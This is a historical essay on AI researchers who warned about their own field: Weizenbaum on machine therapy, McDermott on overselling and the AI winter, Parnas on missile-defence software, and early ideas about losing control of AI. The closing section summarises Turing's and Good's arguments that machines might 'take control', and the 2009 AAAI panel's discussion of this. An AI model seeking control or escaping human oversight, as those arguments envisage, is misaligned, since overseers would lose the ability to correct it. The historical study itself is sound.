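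McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed most sharply over therapy. McCarthy wrote, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". Weizenbaum answered that a lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, the way some surgeons come to see everyone, including themselves.

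The lobotomy example shows that McCarthy's test is incomplete, because a treatment can remove a symptom and still damage the person. But Weizenbaum offered hardly any evidence that machine therapy does this kind of damage. His own account of ELIZA suggests, if anything, that people felt somebody was listening. He made a better argument in 1977, when he wrote that ELIZA had only the power to deceive and that no humane therapy should rest on such a power. Even this argument has a difficulty, since his secretary knew she was typing to a program.

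Buchanan's objection to the remedy was the strongest in any of the reviews. He thought the rule about whole persons was hard to apply, because it is sometimes right to treat people as anonymous units, such as when counting their votes. He also thought the rule about unforeseeable side effects would forbid research on energy, transport and almost any other important subject. Weizenbaum said that he wasn't asking others to adopt his criteria, only to listen to their own inner voice. Buchanan replied that people don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it doesn't necessarily make them safer. He also criticised a passage in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop dangerous research. Buchanan asked how the public or legislators could make an informed decision if scientists gave no reasons.

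These objections are valid. A laboratory director who agreed with everything in the book would still not know which grants to turn down. The remedy Wiener proposed in 1960 had the same weakness.

Buchanan accepted that programs were often too hard to understand and that managers had handed some of their responsibility to the programs. His solution was to design programs that could show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, so that a manager could take responsibility for the result. He credited this attitude, which he considered more constructive, to Wiener, who he thought had not proposed stopping any research. That is fair to *God and Golem, Inc.*, which Buchanan quoted, but it leaves out Wiener's refusal to help with missiles. Buchanan's approach also replaces the question of what to build with the question of how to build it, which suits researchers better because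 they can go on working. One of Weizenbaum's themes similarly became a research subject in *Knowledge Without Wisdom*, Rosenberg's (1980) MIT master's thesis on why people build computer systems that nobody can understand and then have to trust them.

McCarthy attacked the suggestion that the Pentagon was funding speech recognition research to listen to telephone calls, calling it "biased, baseless, false" and apparently malicious. Weizenbaum denied having said so. He had predicted that the government and other large organisations would use the technology for snooping once it existed, and he cited an August 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort nearly all cable and telex traffic leaving the country. He thought only technical limits kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls. Lederberg agreed that such machines might make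 large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but thought they might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding in advance which inventions were dangerous.

Computers now routinely transcribe speech for both purposes, so Weizenbaum was right about the danger and Lederberg was right that it came with a benefit. But neither Lederberg nor Buchanan discussed who was paying for the research, although a sponsor has considerable influence over which use comes first. None of the three Stanford reviewers replied seriously to the request that researchers answer for their military funders.

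### Tone and motives

All four reviewers complained about how Weizenbaum treated his colleagues, whom he had nicknamed the "artificial intelligentsia". Kuipers thought that harsh and sometimes shrill accusations obscured the important concerns the book raised. Buchanan mentioned "backbiting", though he still thought the book deserved discussion. Lederberg said that Weizenbaum had bludgeoned people with quotations from twenty years earlier, and put this down to enthusiasm. Kuipers, Buchanan and Lederberg all found something of value in the book, so their complaint is hard to dismiss as defensiveness. It helps explain why so much of the discussion was about manners, though it doesn't count against Weizenbaum's argument.

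McCarthy also discussed motives. He called the book "moralistic and incoherent", traced its positions to the ideology of the "new left", and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum compared the "new left" charge to calling someone a "commie" and described the claim about appointments as "bizarre and absurd". Even if both charges were true, they would have no bearing on whether a computer should act as a therapist. The two men also argued over a footnote. McCarthy objected that Weizenbaum had quoted an internal memorandum without naming its author, and Weizenbaum said that the author had allowed this on condition of anonymity. McCarthy's files contain a note asking the computer scientist Edward Fredkin whether he remembered it the same way.

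### How alone he was

Journalists often describe Weizenbaum as a solitary heretic, and he told the *New York Times* in 1977 that he was one. According to *The New Republic*, colleagues called him a "carbon-based chauvinist", meaning that he was prejudiced against artificial beings. When he criticised a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in 1983, they answered in *The New York Review of Books* that his friends in computer science were "really getting bored" with him.

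Weizenbaum placed himself in a line of technology critics from outside the field that included Hannah Arendt, Jacques Ellul, Theodore Roszak and, above all, the historian Lewis Mumford, who read the whole manuscript. Mumford persuaded him that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists have been shouting for ages. When McCarthy told Weizenbaum, as an insult, that he must have learned his prose style from Mumford, Weizenbaum was delighted. Because the book partly restated an argument others had already made, reviewers had less reason to treat it as the complaint of one disappointed programmer.

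Weizenbaum wrote to Mumford in March 1976 that many colleagues had thanked him for the book and shared his concerns but had not said so in public. This is his own account, and people who thank an author in person are likely to be kind. If it is roughly right, though, public reviews understated his support among computer scientists. The book also had a large readership, and MIT's student newspaper called it a best-seller in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview by ben-Aaron (1985).

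Weizenbaum was lonely all the same. His letters to Mumford became gloomier, and in 1978 he wrote that the world seemed to be getting worse exponentially while his efforts could grow only linearly. He had lost friends, but he had tenure and kept his job at MIT until he retired in 1988. Junior researchers who depended on military grants could not have expected to lose so little, which may be one reason they kept quiet. Weizenbaum moved back to Germany in 1996 and found a more receptive public there.

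### The ELIZA effect and the law

Researchers most readily took up the part of Weizenbaum's warning that they now call the "ELIZA effect". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as people's tendency to read far more understanding than they should into words that a computer has strung together. This definition is accurate and useful, but it describes only an error by users, whereas Weizenbaum had also blamed the psychiatrists and programmers who wanted to take advantage of that error. This is a clear case of absorption, because researchers could study the effect, and companies could design for it, without accepting that there was anything they ought not to build.

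Sandvig (2015), in *What I'm Reading This Week*, described Weizenbaum's book as a contribution to a debate "that has now passed by", citing its serious discussion of whether computers would serve as psychotherapists. Eight years later, a head of safety at OpenAI wrote that a spoken conversation with ChatGPT had left her feeling "heard & warm". She added that she had never tried therapy but that this was probably it.

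By then millions of people could have such conversations. Reports followed that some users had become delusional or suicidal after long exchanges with chatbots, including teenagers who had confided in artificial companions. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that chatbots are "products, not professionals," according to Smithsonian magazine. She said that people can become powerfully attached to chatbots, which have neither the ethical training nor the oversight to handle that attachment.

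In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and some other support. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make decisions about treatment on its own, and the state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation. The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, a more ordinary concern than Weizenbaum's fear about what it means to be human. Yet the ban, like Weizenbaum's position, makes no exception for a program that works. McCarthy would have allowed one. The ban hurts companies that sell AI therapy and anyone in Illinois who would have used it because they could not find or afford a human therapist.

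## Warnings inside the expert-systems boom, 1976–1987

In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum criticised his fellow AI researchers for what they were willing to build. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, criticised them that year for overselling their work, to themselves as much as to anyone else. He worried about the field's credibility, and later about its funding, so the researchers he asked to change stood to lose if they didn't.

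### A program part called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He thought researchers were right to explore weird ideas, but he wanted them to stop naming parts of a program after what they hoped those parts would do. He called such names "wishful mnemonics".

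If a researcher writes a program that processes English sentences and calls its main loop UNDERSTAND, people who read the program will tend to assume that the loop understands, though the name doesn't change what the computer does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remark that the researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood anything.

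He also mocked researchers who list the faults of a program's first version as if that were the same as writing the second. Paine (2009) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary of the paper, that this discourages others from doing the work.

To follow McDermott's advice, researchers would have had to give up only some vanity and perhaps publish a less impressive paper. Nor could they complain about his manners, as Weizenbaum's reviewers had, because he admitted to making the same mistakes and ended by joking that saying anything good about anyone was "beyond the scope of this paper". The paper became a small classic, and John Haugeland reprinted it in a 1981 collection, *Mind Design*. Researchers adopted McDermott's phrase but kept choosing hopeful names. Mitchell found the same habit 45 years after the paper appeared, in the names of tests for language programs,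 such as "reading comprehension", which measure only a narrow version of the skill.

### How an expert system works, and where it fails

By the early 1980s companies were selling AI, so customers could be misled as well as colleagues. The main product was the expert system, which usually applied its rules by ready-made tactics and seldom reasoned from first principles, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik explain in *Expert Systems* (1986). Here are two rules for repairing central heating:

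- Rule 1: If the boiler is running and the radiators are cold, then the pump is not moving water.
- Rule 2: If the pump is not moving water and it has electric power, then replace the pump.

A plumber types in that the boiler is running, the radiators are cold and the pump has power. The first two facts match Rule 1, so the program adds the rule's conclusion about the pump to its list of facts. That conclusion and the third fact match Rule 2, so the program recommends a new pump. The part that matches facts to rules, called the inference engine, contains nothing about heating, so a company can sell it as an empty "shell" for customers to fill with rules about mortgages or blood infections.

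"Knowledge engineers" wrote the rules. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, they interviewed an expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert whenever the program made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who did most to promote the approach, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

Now suppose somebody closed all the radiator valves for the summer and forgot to open them. The plumber types the same three facts, and the program again recommends a new pump. A human plumber would probably try a valve first, but might never have mentioned this in an interview because it seemed too obvious. Mitchell blames gaps like this for the systems' brittleness, meaning they often failed in situations their rules did not cover. The engineer can add "and the valves are open" to Rule 1, but then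 has to check every other rule that uses the conclusion about the pump. When a manufacturer brings out a boiler with two pumps, both rules need rewriting.

### XCON

The best-known commercial success was XCON, also called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a Massachusetts computer maker, began developing it in 1978 with John McDermott (not Drew McDermott) of Carnegie Mellon University. DEC's customers could combine tens of thousands of parts, and XCON worked out which ones an order needed. It started with 480 rules and eventually configured almost every computer DEC sold. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million, including savings from a related system.

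*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC designed a new language and began rewriting the program in it. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems.

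Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost DEC less than $12 million a year, well below the savings it claimed. A firm that saved one or two million dollars with an expert system could not have paid for anything similar, so XCON was a poor guide to what most customers could expect.

### The panel of 1984

At the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) annual conference in Austin, Texas, in 1984, companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp demonstrated some of the field's first commercial products in the exhibition hall (Johnson, *Machinery of the Mind*, 1984). Drew McDermott, by then at Yale, opened a panel discussion at the conference. He said that researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years felt a "deep unease" that expectations were too high. *AI Magazine* printed the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

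McDermott then described a worst case five years ahead. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme collapses because its driverless vehicles don't work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed attempt to build AI computers by 1992, fails, and so does every start-up. Large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. He thought neither this nor a milder version was likely, but he wanted colleagues to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

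John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would stop funding the field. He said customers might have mistaken expectations about what the programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed and how often a finished system would make mistakes. In each case, he argued, they would become better informed and carry on, as long as some of the systems were useful. An audience member asked him to name successful systems other than his own. He listed several, but said he didn't know how regularly their owners used them or how much money the systems saved. Another listener objected that companies training their staff from one book and a tutorial did have high expectations.

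Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought newspapers were irrelevant and expected trouble from exactly those companies. Large firms were setting up AI groups with people who had hardly any background in the subject. When the groups produced little, he expected the firms' presidents to complain to officials as senior as the Secretary of Defense. Schank also admitted that he had overpromised. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much. Schank had answered that the work was fun and that he could do it in ten years, but he had not done it. He now wanted some researchers to deliver the working systems the field had promised, and others to go back to science.

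Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but enough successes to keep the government interested. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut back its speech-understanding research in the 1970s after people judged it a failure. Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil". He wasn't sure anybody could do much to soften a downturn.

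B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. He thought people were wrong to believe that more rules and faster machines would solve everything. He proposed that researchers state what each advance could and could not do, so that customers would know which problems to try it on. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, told the researchers that public fears of AI were as strong as public hopes, and that researchers should have something substantial to say about jobs and privacy.

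Near the end, someone from a large corporation said its four-person AI group was already dropping the term "AI" and replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" to keep expectations down. Drew McDermott had listed renaming among the symptoms of a collapse, and at least one company was doing it before the collapse.

### What happened next

The boom continued for about two years. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* reports about 5,100 people at the 1986 conference, with 110 exhibitors in 80,000 square feet.

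The market for Lisp machines failed first. These were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. Symbolics, the market leader, lost over $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 fiscal year, and about $7 million more in the next six months. The four leading expert-system software companies (Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and the Carnegie Group) all lost money in 1987–88 and cut staff. John McDermott had founded the Carnegie Group, and Feigenbaum had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

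Government support changed direction more slowly. Total federal spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, by the National Research Council's figures, so public money was still plentiful when the companies were already in trouble. DARPA did give up its driverless land vehicle at the end of 1987, and *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, dates the end of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. Research also continued. The ConfIDent conference database lists 817 submitted papers for 1986 (*AAAI 1986*, 2023) and 892 for 1990 (*AAAI 1990*, 2023).

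According to Communications of the ACM, the collapse took place "just as described". That slightly overstates it, since some companies survived and researchers could still find money. But Drew McDermott was right about the direction, the timing and several details, including that people would avoid the field's name. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

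John McDermott's argument held up less well, though customers may not have been as angry as Schank predicted. Most companies could not develop the skills to use the software, and found they had to hire new experts for a system meant to replace experts. Customers did become better informed, as McDermott had predicted, but then stopped buying.

### Why so little changed

Nobody punished Drew McDermott, and hardly anyone on the panel denied that people were promising too much. But each company and laboratory gained from its own promises, while the whole field shared the losses from breaking them. In a hypothetical industry of twenty companies, each would lose $10 million in a collapse. One of them can lower the chance of a collapse by one percentage point by telling customers how much maintenance its product needs, but it will lose $1 million in sales to less candid rivals. Its honesty would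 save each company $100,000 on average, or $2 million in total, so the industry would be better off but the honest company would be $900,000 worse off. A promise normally commits the person who makes it, as a history of AI's booms in Technology's Stories points out, but here other people could bear the losses if it was broken.

Laboratories were also tempted to overpromise. Schank said a DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it. A cautious proposal would have done little to protect the field if the next applicant promised more.

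"Disciplining ourselves" therefore required someone with authority over the whole field. DARPA could have refused to fund inflated proposals, but it had promoted its own programme to Congress by promising military applications. AAAI could have set standards for exhibitors' claims, at the risk of losing some of them as exhibitors. Nobody on the panel proposed either step. Schank suggested a second conference without sales booths or tutorials. John McCarthy replied from the floor that AAAI already sponsored workshops and that anyone who wanted to organise one should contact him.

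Many researchers could also expect to get through a collapse. One listener advised younger people to call themselves computer scientists if the jobs disappeared, and mathematicians if that failed. Investors, customers and company employees had more to lose, but few of them attended.

Greater honesty might not have prevented the collapse. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, gives the failure to manage expectations as one of several causes. Founders had little management experience, their products often didn't work with customers' existing computers, and ordinary machines improved so quickly that customers had less and less reason to buy a Lisp machine. Honesty would have spared some customers a bad purchase, but expert systems would still have been expensive to maintain.

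Feigenbaum gave a different warning in the same period and got much more of what he asked for. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan was about to overtake the United States in computing, and he called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Taxpayers would fund the programme, and AI researchers and companies, including his own, stood to receive the money. Phillips writes that Feigenbaum succeeded in directing funds into AI research, although the fear of Japan's imminent superiority proved unfounded.

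## Computer scientists against military AI and missile defence, 1983–1988

In 1984, Drew McDermott feared that the Pentagon's AI projects would fail and that the field would lose its funding as a result. Other computer scientists were more worried that the armed forces would come to depend on what the projects produced. They objected to two programmes that began in 1983.

### The two programmes

The smaller was Strategic Computing, DARPA's ten-year AI programme. Besides the driverless land vehicle, DARPA promised an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system to help naval commanders follow a fight and choose a response. It argued in its plan that future wars might move too fast for people, and gave missile defence as an extreme case in which commanders would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

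The larger programme, missile defence, began in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars", was to use several layers of weapons, many in orbit, to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads on their way to the United States. Software would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the weapon had hit. In *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment expected even an early version to track hundreds of thousands of objects with little or no human help. In October 1983 the Pentagon's own study team, under James Fletcher, had already concluded that the software would be far more difficult to produce than any that civil or military programmers had written.

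### The case against Strategic Computing

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a mailing list among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces how CPSR's ideas of responsible computing changed up to 1992.

In 1984 three members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility published an assessment of Strategic Computing, the Pentagon's AI programme. Severo Ornstein had helped build the ARPANET, the Pentagon network that led to the internet, while Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox, he as a computer scientist and she as an anthropologist. They argued that an AI system, like any other computer system, may act inappropriately in a situation its designers did not anticipate. Expert systems already had this weakness, and customers could usually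 tolerate it, but a mistake in a nuclear crisis might be impossible to undo. They therefore wanted to keep AI out of any decision with potentially devastating consequences. The Pentagon would have had to give up some of the uses it was funding, and AI laboratories would have lost grants.

DARPA kept the programme going, and the plan's argument about speed remained its justification for automation. A commander who is short of time might want an automatic system, but the shortage does not improve the system's judgement. Many officers expected the technology to work. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, Colonel Carl O'Berry, who ran an Air Force research centre, predicted that the next few years would bring "absolutely amazing" demonstrations of battle management.

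### Parnas resigns

David Parnas was a software engineer, not an AI researcher, so he is a builder only in a loose sense. But he was an insider who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and in 1985 the SDI office put him on a panel to identify the computing problems it would have to solve. The New York Times (1985) reported that he made up his mind after the panel's first meeting and some further thought. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He told the newspaper that he did not object to weapons development in general, and he remained a consultant to the Navy.

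Parnas first explained why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A slightly heavier lorry makes a bridge sag slightly more, so engineers can calculate what will happen between the loads they test. A program can be in an enormous number of states, and a tiny change in its input may produce a completely different result. Programmers cope by releasing a program, waiting for it to fail and correcting it. Parnas argued that they could not do this with missile defence, for three reasons.

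Programmers could not know the requirements for missile defence software. They would have to make assumptions about the targets, but the Soviet Union would decide what its warheads and decoys looked like, and could change them on the day of the attack. It would also try to destroy parts of the defence, so nobody could say in advance which sensors and computers would still be working.

Nobody could test the missile defence system realistically either, because that would have required staging a nuclear attack. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required long tests on the ground and then in flight, and errors still turned up in combat.

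Finally, programmers would have no time for repairs, because a missile attack would be over before they could find the first error. They had repaired other military software in the field, flying to Navy ships by helicopter and leaving debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

Parnas then considered technologies that might rescue the project, including AI. He thought AI's rule-based programs were even less trustworthy than ordinary ones, because programmers kept adding rules for cases they had missed until nobody could predict what the program would do. Admirers of expert systems always gave him the same example, DEC's XCON, and he had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare". Expert systems were also meant to copy human experts, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

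Parnas also objected to program verification, a seemingly more promising method that proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but his deeper objection was that a proof cannot show that the specification itself is right. For example, a specification might tell the software to ignore objects that cool quickly, because an empty balloon cools faster than a heavy warhead. If Soviet engineers put a small heater in each balloon, the software would fire at the balloons, exactly as specified. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, fails for the same reason.

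Parnas concluded that scientists had a duty to tell the president and the public that they had "no technological magic" to offer. Some colleagues had told him privately that nobody could build the software but that the project should continue because it might pay for good research. He wanted them to stop pretending, and he wanted scientists and engineers outside the SDI office to judge the research on its merits. Under his proposals, contractors and university laboratories would have lost money and the president would have had to give up the shield he had promised. Parnas also wrote that all the panel's members "stand to profit" if the programme continued. That was a good reason to have their work checked independently, though it did not mean they were wrong.

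Others also raised the software problem. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* reprints an article about it from the June 1985 *Atlantic*, published the month Parnas resigned. That December, Lin (1985) wrote in *Scientific American*, in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, that reliable software for missile defence might be impossible.

### The panel's answer

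The rest of the panel finished its work without Parnas. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that industry could develop the necessary hardware and software within several years. But the panel conceded that the software would contain errors, that nobody could hold a full-scale test short of war, and that neither AI nor verification would be enough on its own. It also rejected the designs contractors had shown it. The contractors had chosen the weapons and sensors first and treated software as something to add later, for less than 5% of the cost. The panel thought the result would be too complicated to build or test.

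The panel proposed a design that needed simpler software. In a tightly coordinated defence, every weapon needs information about what all the others are doing. The panel preferred small "battle groups" of satellites that would mostly choose targets independently. Two groups would sometimes fire at the same missile, but in the panel's preliminary simulations this took only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination.

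The panel accepted this waste because it thought engineers could test a loose system in parts. If a type of nuclear missile hits its target in 16 out of 20 trials, planners can assume that about 80% of a large force would hit, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. The panel wanted to reason about battle groups in the same way.

This is a good answer to the worry that one error could bring down the entire defence, but a much weaker one to the balloon with a heater, which would fool every group that used the same rule. The panel recommended having different companies write different versions of the software, but they would all have to guess what the enemy would do. The panel also admitted that some coordination was worth keeping while the warheads coasted through space, and that engineers would have to rely on simulations to test it.

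The Office of Technology Assessment later also found that software for exchanging a little information between groups would be nearly as hard to write as software for exchanging a lot, and that nobody had made the analysis behind the 20% figure available.

### Others who thought it possible

Other defenders of the project denied that computer science gave any grounds for opposing it. *Statement on SDI*, an unsigned draft from August 1985 in John McCarthy's files at Stanford, was presumably written by him. It argued that no principle of computer science ruled out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code, and cited AT&T's telephone-switching software, with close to 50 million lines, as a success. It also expressed a fear that colleagues had exaggerated the relevance of their expertise "in order to support the anti-SDI cause".

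McCarthy was right that no such principle exists, and some critics did talk as if a large program had to be free of errors to be of any use. Parnas's objection did not depend on that claim, because it concerned what programmers could find out before the war. His record of military work also makes the political charge implausible in his case. The telephone example supports Parnas more than it supports McCarthy. Engineers who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems told Congress that, despite rigorous tests, new equipment rarely performed reliably when first connected to the network. They had made the network dependable by using and repairing it.

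Frederick Brooks, one of the best-known authorities on large software projects, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build missile defence software with existing methods. But his own book advised managers to plan to throw away the first version of a new system, because they would have to anyway, and a missile defence might get only one chance.

### The report to Congress

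Congress ordered its own study in a spending law for fiscal 1986, and in the accompanying report the conferees specifically asked about software. Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had compiled the Eastport report, sat on the study's advisory panel. The Office of Technology Assessment delivered a classified version in August 1987. The public version came out in May 1988, after a long argument with the Defense Department, which still withheld three chapters.

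The office found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined catastrophic failure as 10% or less of the expected performance, such as stopping 1,000 warheads when the designers had expected to stop 10,000. It used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously, a weaker claim than the Los Angeles Times headline "Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work". The report also noted that Soviet engineers would partly control how often the Americans had to change their software, because each new countermeasure would require a response, and that each change could introduce new errors.

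SDI officials replied that they could manage the software problems and test the system adequately. They said the armed forces had already deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence without complete tests. The comparison with Minuteman is doubtful because, as the Eastport panel noted, crews can test those missiles one at a time.

The officials had a better argument: the defence did not have to be trustworthy to be useful. By 1987 they were proposing a first phase that would stop at most a modest fraction of Soviet warheads and was meant to make an attack harder to plan. Even software that American leaders could not be sure would work might deter Soviet leaders, who could not be sure it would fail. Parnas had judged the project against Reagan's promise, which required extremely high confidence. A president who wanted only to add to Soviet doubts could accept nearly everything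 Parnas wrote and still build the system, but he could not honestly tell the public that it would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

### What the warnings changed

The SDI office responded to Parnas's warning by funding research on battle management. In a memorandum of February 1986, it agreed with the panel that this was potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to hold up everything else. By June 1987 it had committed about $276 million to battle management. Simulation received $78 million of this, far more than work on making the software dependable, which received $2.5 million for new methods of software engineering and $3.1 million for fault tolerance, the ability to keep working after something fails.

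The programme as a whole kept growing. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986), which came ten months after Parnas's resignation, requested $4.8 billion for the following fiscal year. *Future SDI (Strategic Defense Initiative) decision making*, written almost five years after Reagan's speech, reported that Congress gave the SDI less than its managers wanted but continued to increase its funding. It also reported a common complaint that the goal had shifted from protecting the population to deterrence. SDI officials denied having changed the goal, and there is no good evidence that Parnas caused the shift. He may have had more influence on Congress, which asked about software within six months of his resignation.

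The software argument probably did little by itself to end the SDI, because the programme had many other problems. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would take several more years of research just to learn whether beam weapons were feasible. Soviet nuclear weapons could probably have crippled the satellites of an early system, and decoys were likely to cost less than the means of finding them. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed most of the reason for an enormous shield. The Clinton administration ended the SDI in 1993 and gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles.

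CPSR's assessment had even less visible effect. DARPA later cut back Strategic Computing because it was disappointed with the technology. The critics had asked DARPA to renounce certain uses of AI even if the technology improved, but the agency never did.

Parnas seems to have faced no punishment beyond losing his place on the panel, and the Pentagon could easily do without one consultant. Google's managers were in a weaker position in 2018, when thousands of their own employees objected to a military contract. The dispute also reached the next generation of programmers through Bowyer (2002), who turned it into an ethics case for computing students, some in their first year.

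## How loss of control became a research subject, 1951–2016

Builders who worried about losing control of AI had no existing systems to check their concerns against, whereas David Parnas could check his objections to missile defence against military software he had worked on. For about sixty years, most AI researchers left the subject to novelists and futurists. Between 2014 and 2016, some researchers turned it into a branch of engineering, with grants, papers and jobs.

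### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, warned about losing control of machines in two talks around 1951. In a lecture, he said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them at some stage "to take control". He was milder on BBC radio that May, saying that even if people kept such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans would feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

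Hardly anyone responded to Turing's radio talk. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found only one review of it. The reviewer, Martin Armstrong, disliked the idea that machines could think, but only because he believed it misused the word "think". In another talk in the series, the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing had not asked anyone to do anything, so people had little to respond to.

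I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, took the idea further. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". In 1965 he published the argument in its best-known form:

- An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
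- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
- Those machines could design better ones still, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
- The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

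The weak point in Good's argument is the fourth step. If every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as good as the original. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before (10% of the original machine's ability, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement will never reach 20%. Good's premises allow either result. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument more cautiously, holding that AI will reach human level, then pass it, then go far beyond it, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the process. He allowed centuries for AI to reach human level, whereas Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

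Good's 1965 article began with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out both this claim and his condition that the machine be docile. Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind. In a short autobiography written for an award in 1998, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. Nobody read the autobiography aloud at the ceremony, and Good's former assistant gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

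Chalmers writes that academics largely failed to appreciate the 1965 article, and that later discussion took place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small organisation. He suggests academics were put off because the idea seemed speculative.

### The field's official answer

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel's task was to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties and consider whether researchers needed guidelines. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, and none from the Singularity Institute.

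The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) cautioned in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the two meetings differed. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, after a sudden advance, while AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

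One of the panel's three groups dealt with loss of control, which Horvitz and Selman introduced as a concern of "lay people" that science fiction had made popular. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control, but still thought researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The group proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to shorter-term problems. This reassurance doesn't fit well with the call for more research, since some members thought nobody had properly studied the probability of an intelligence explosion.

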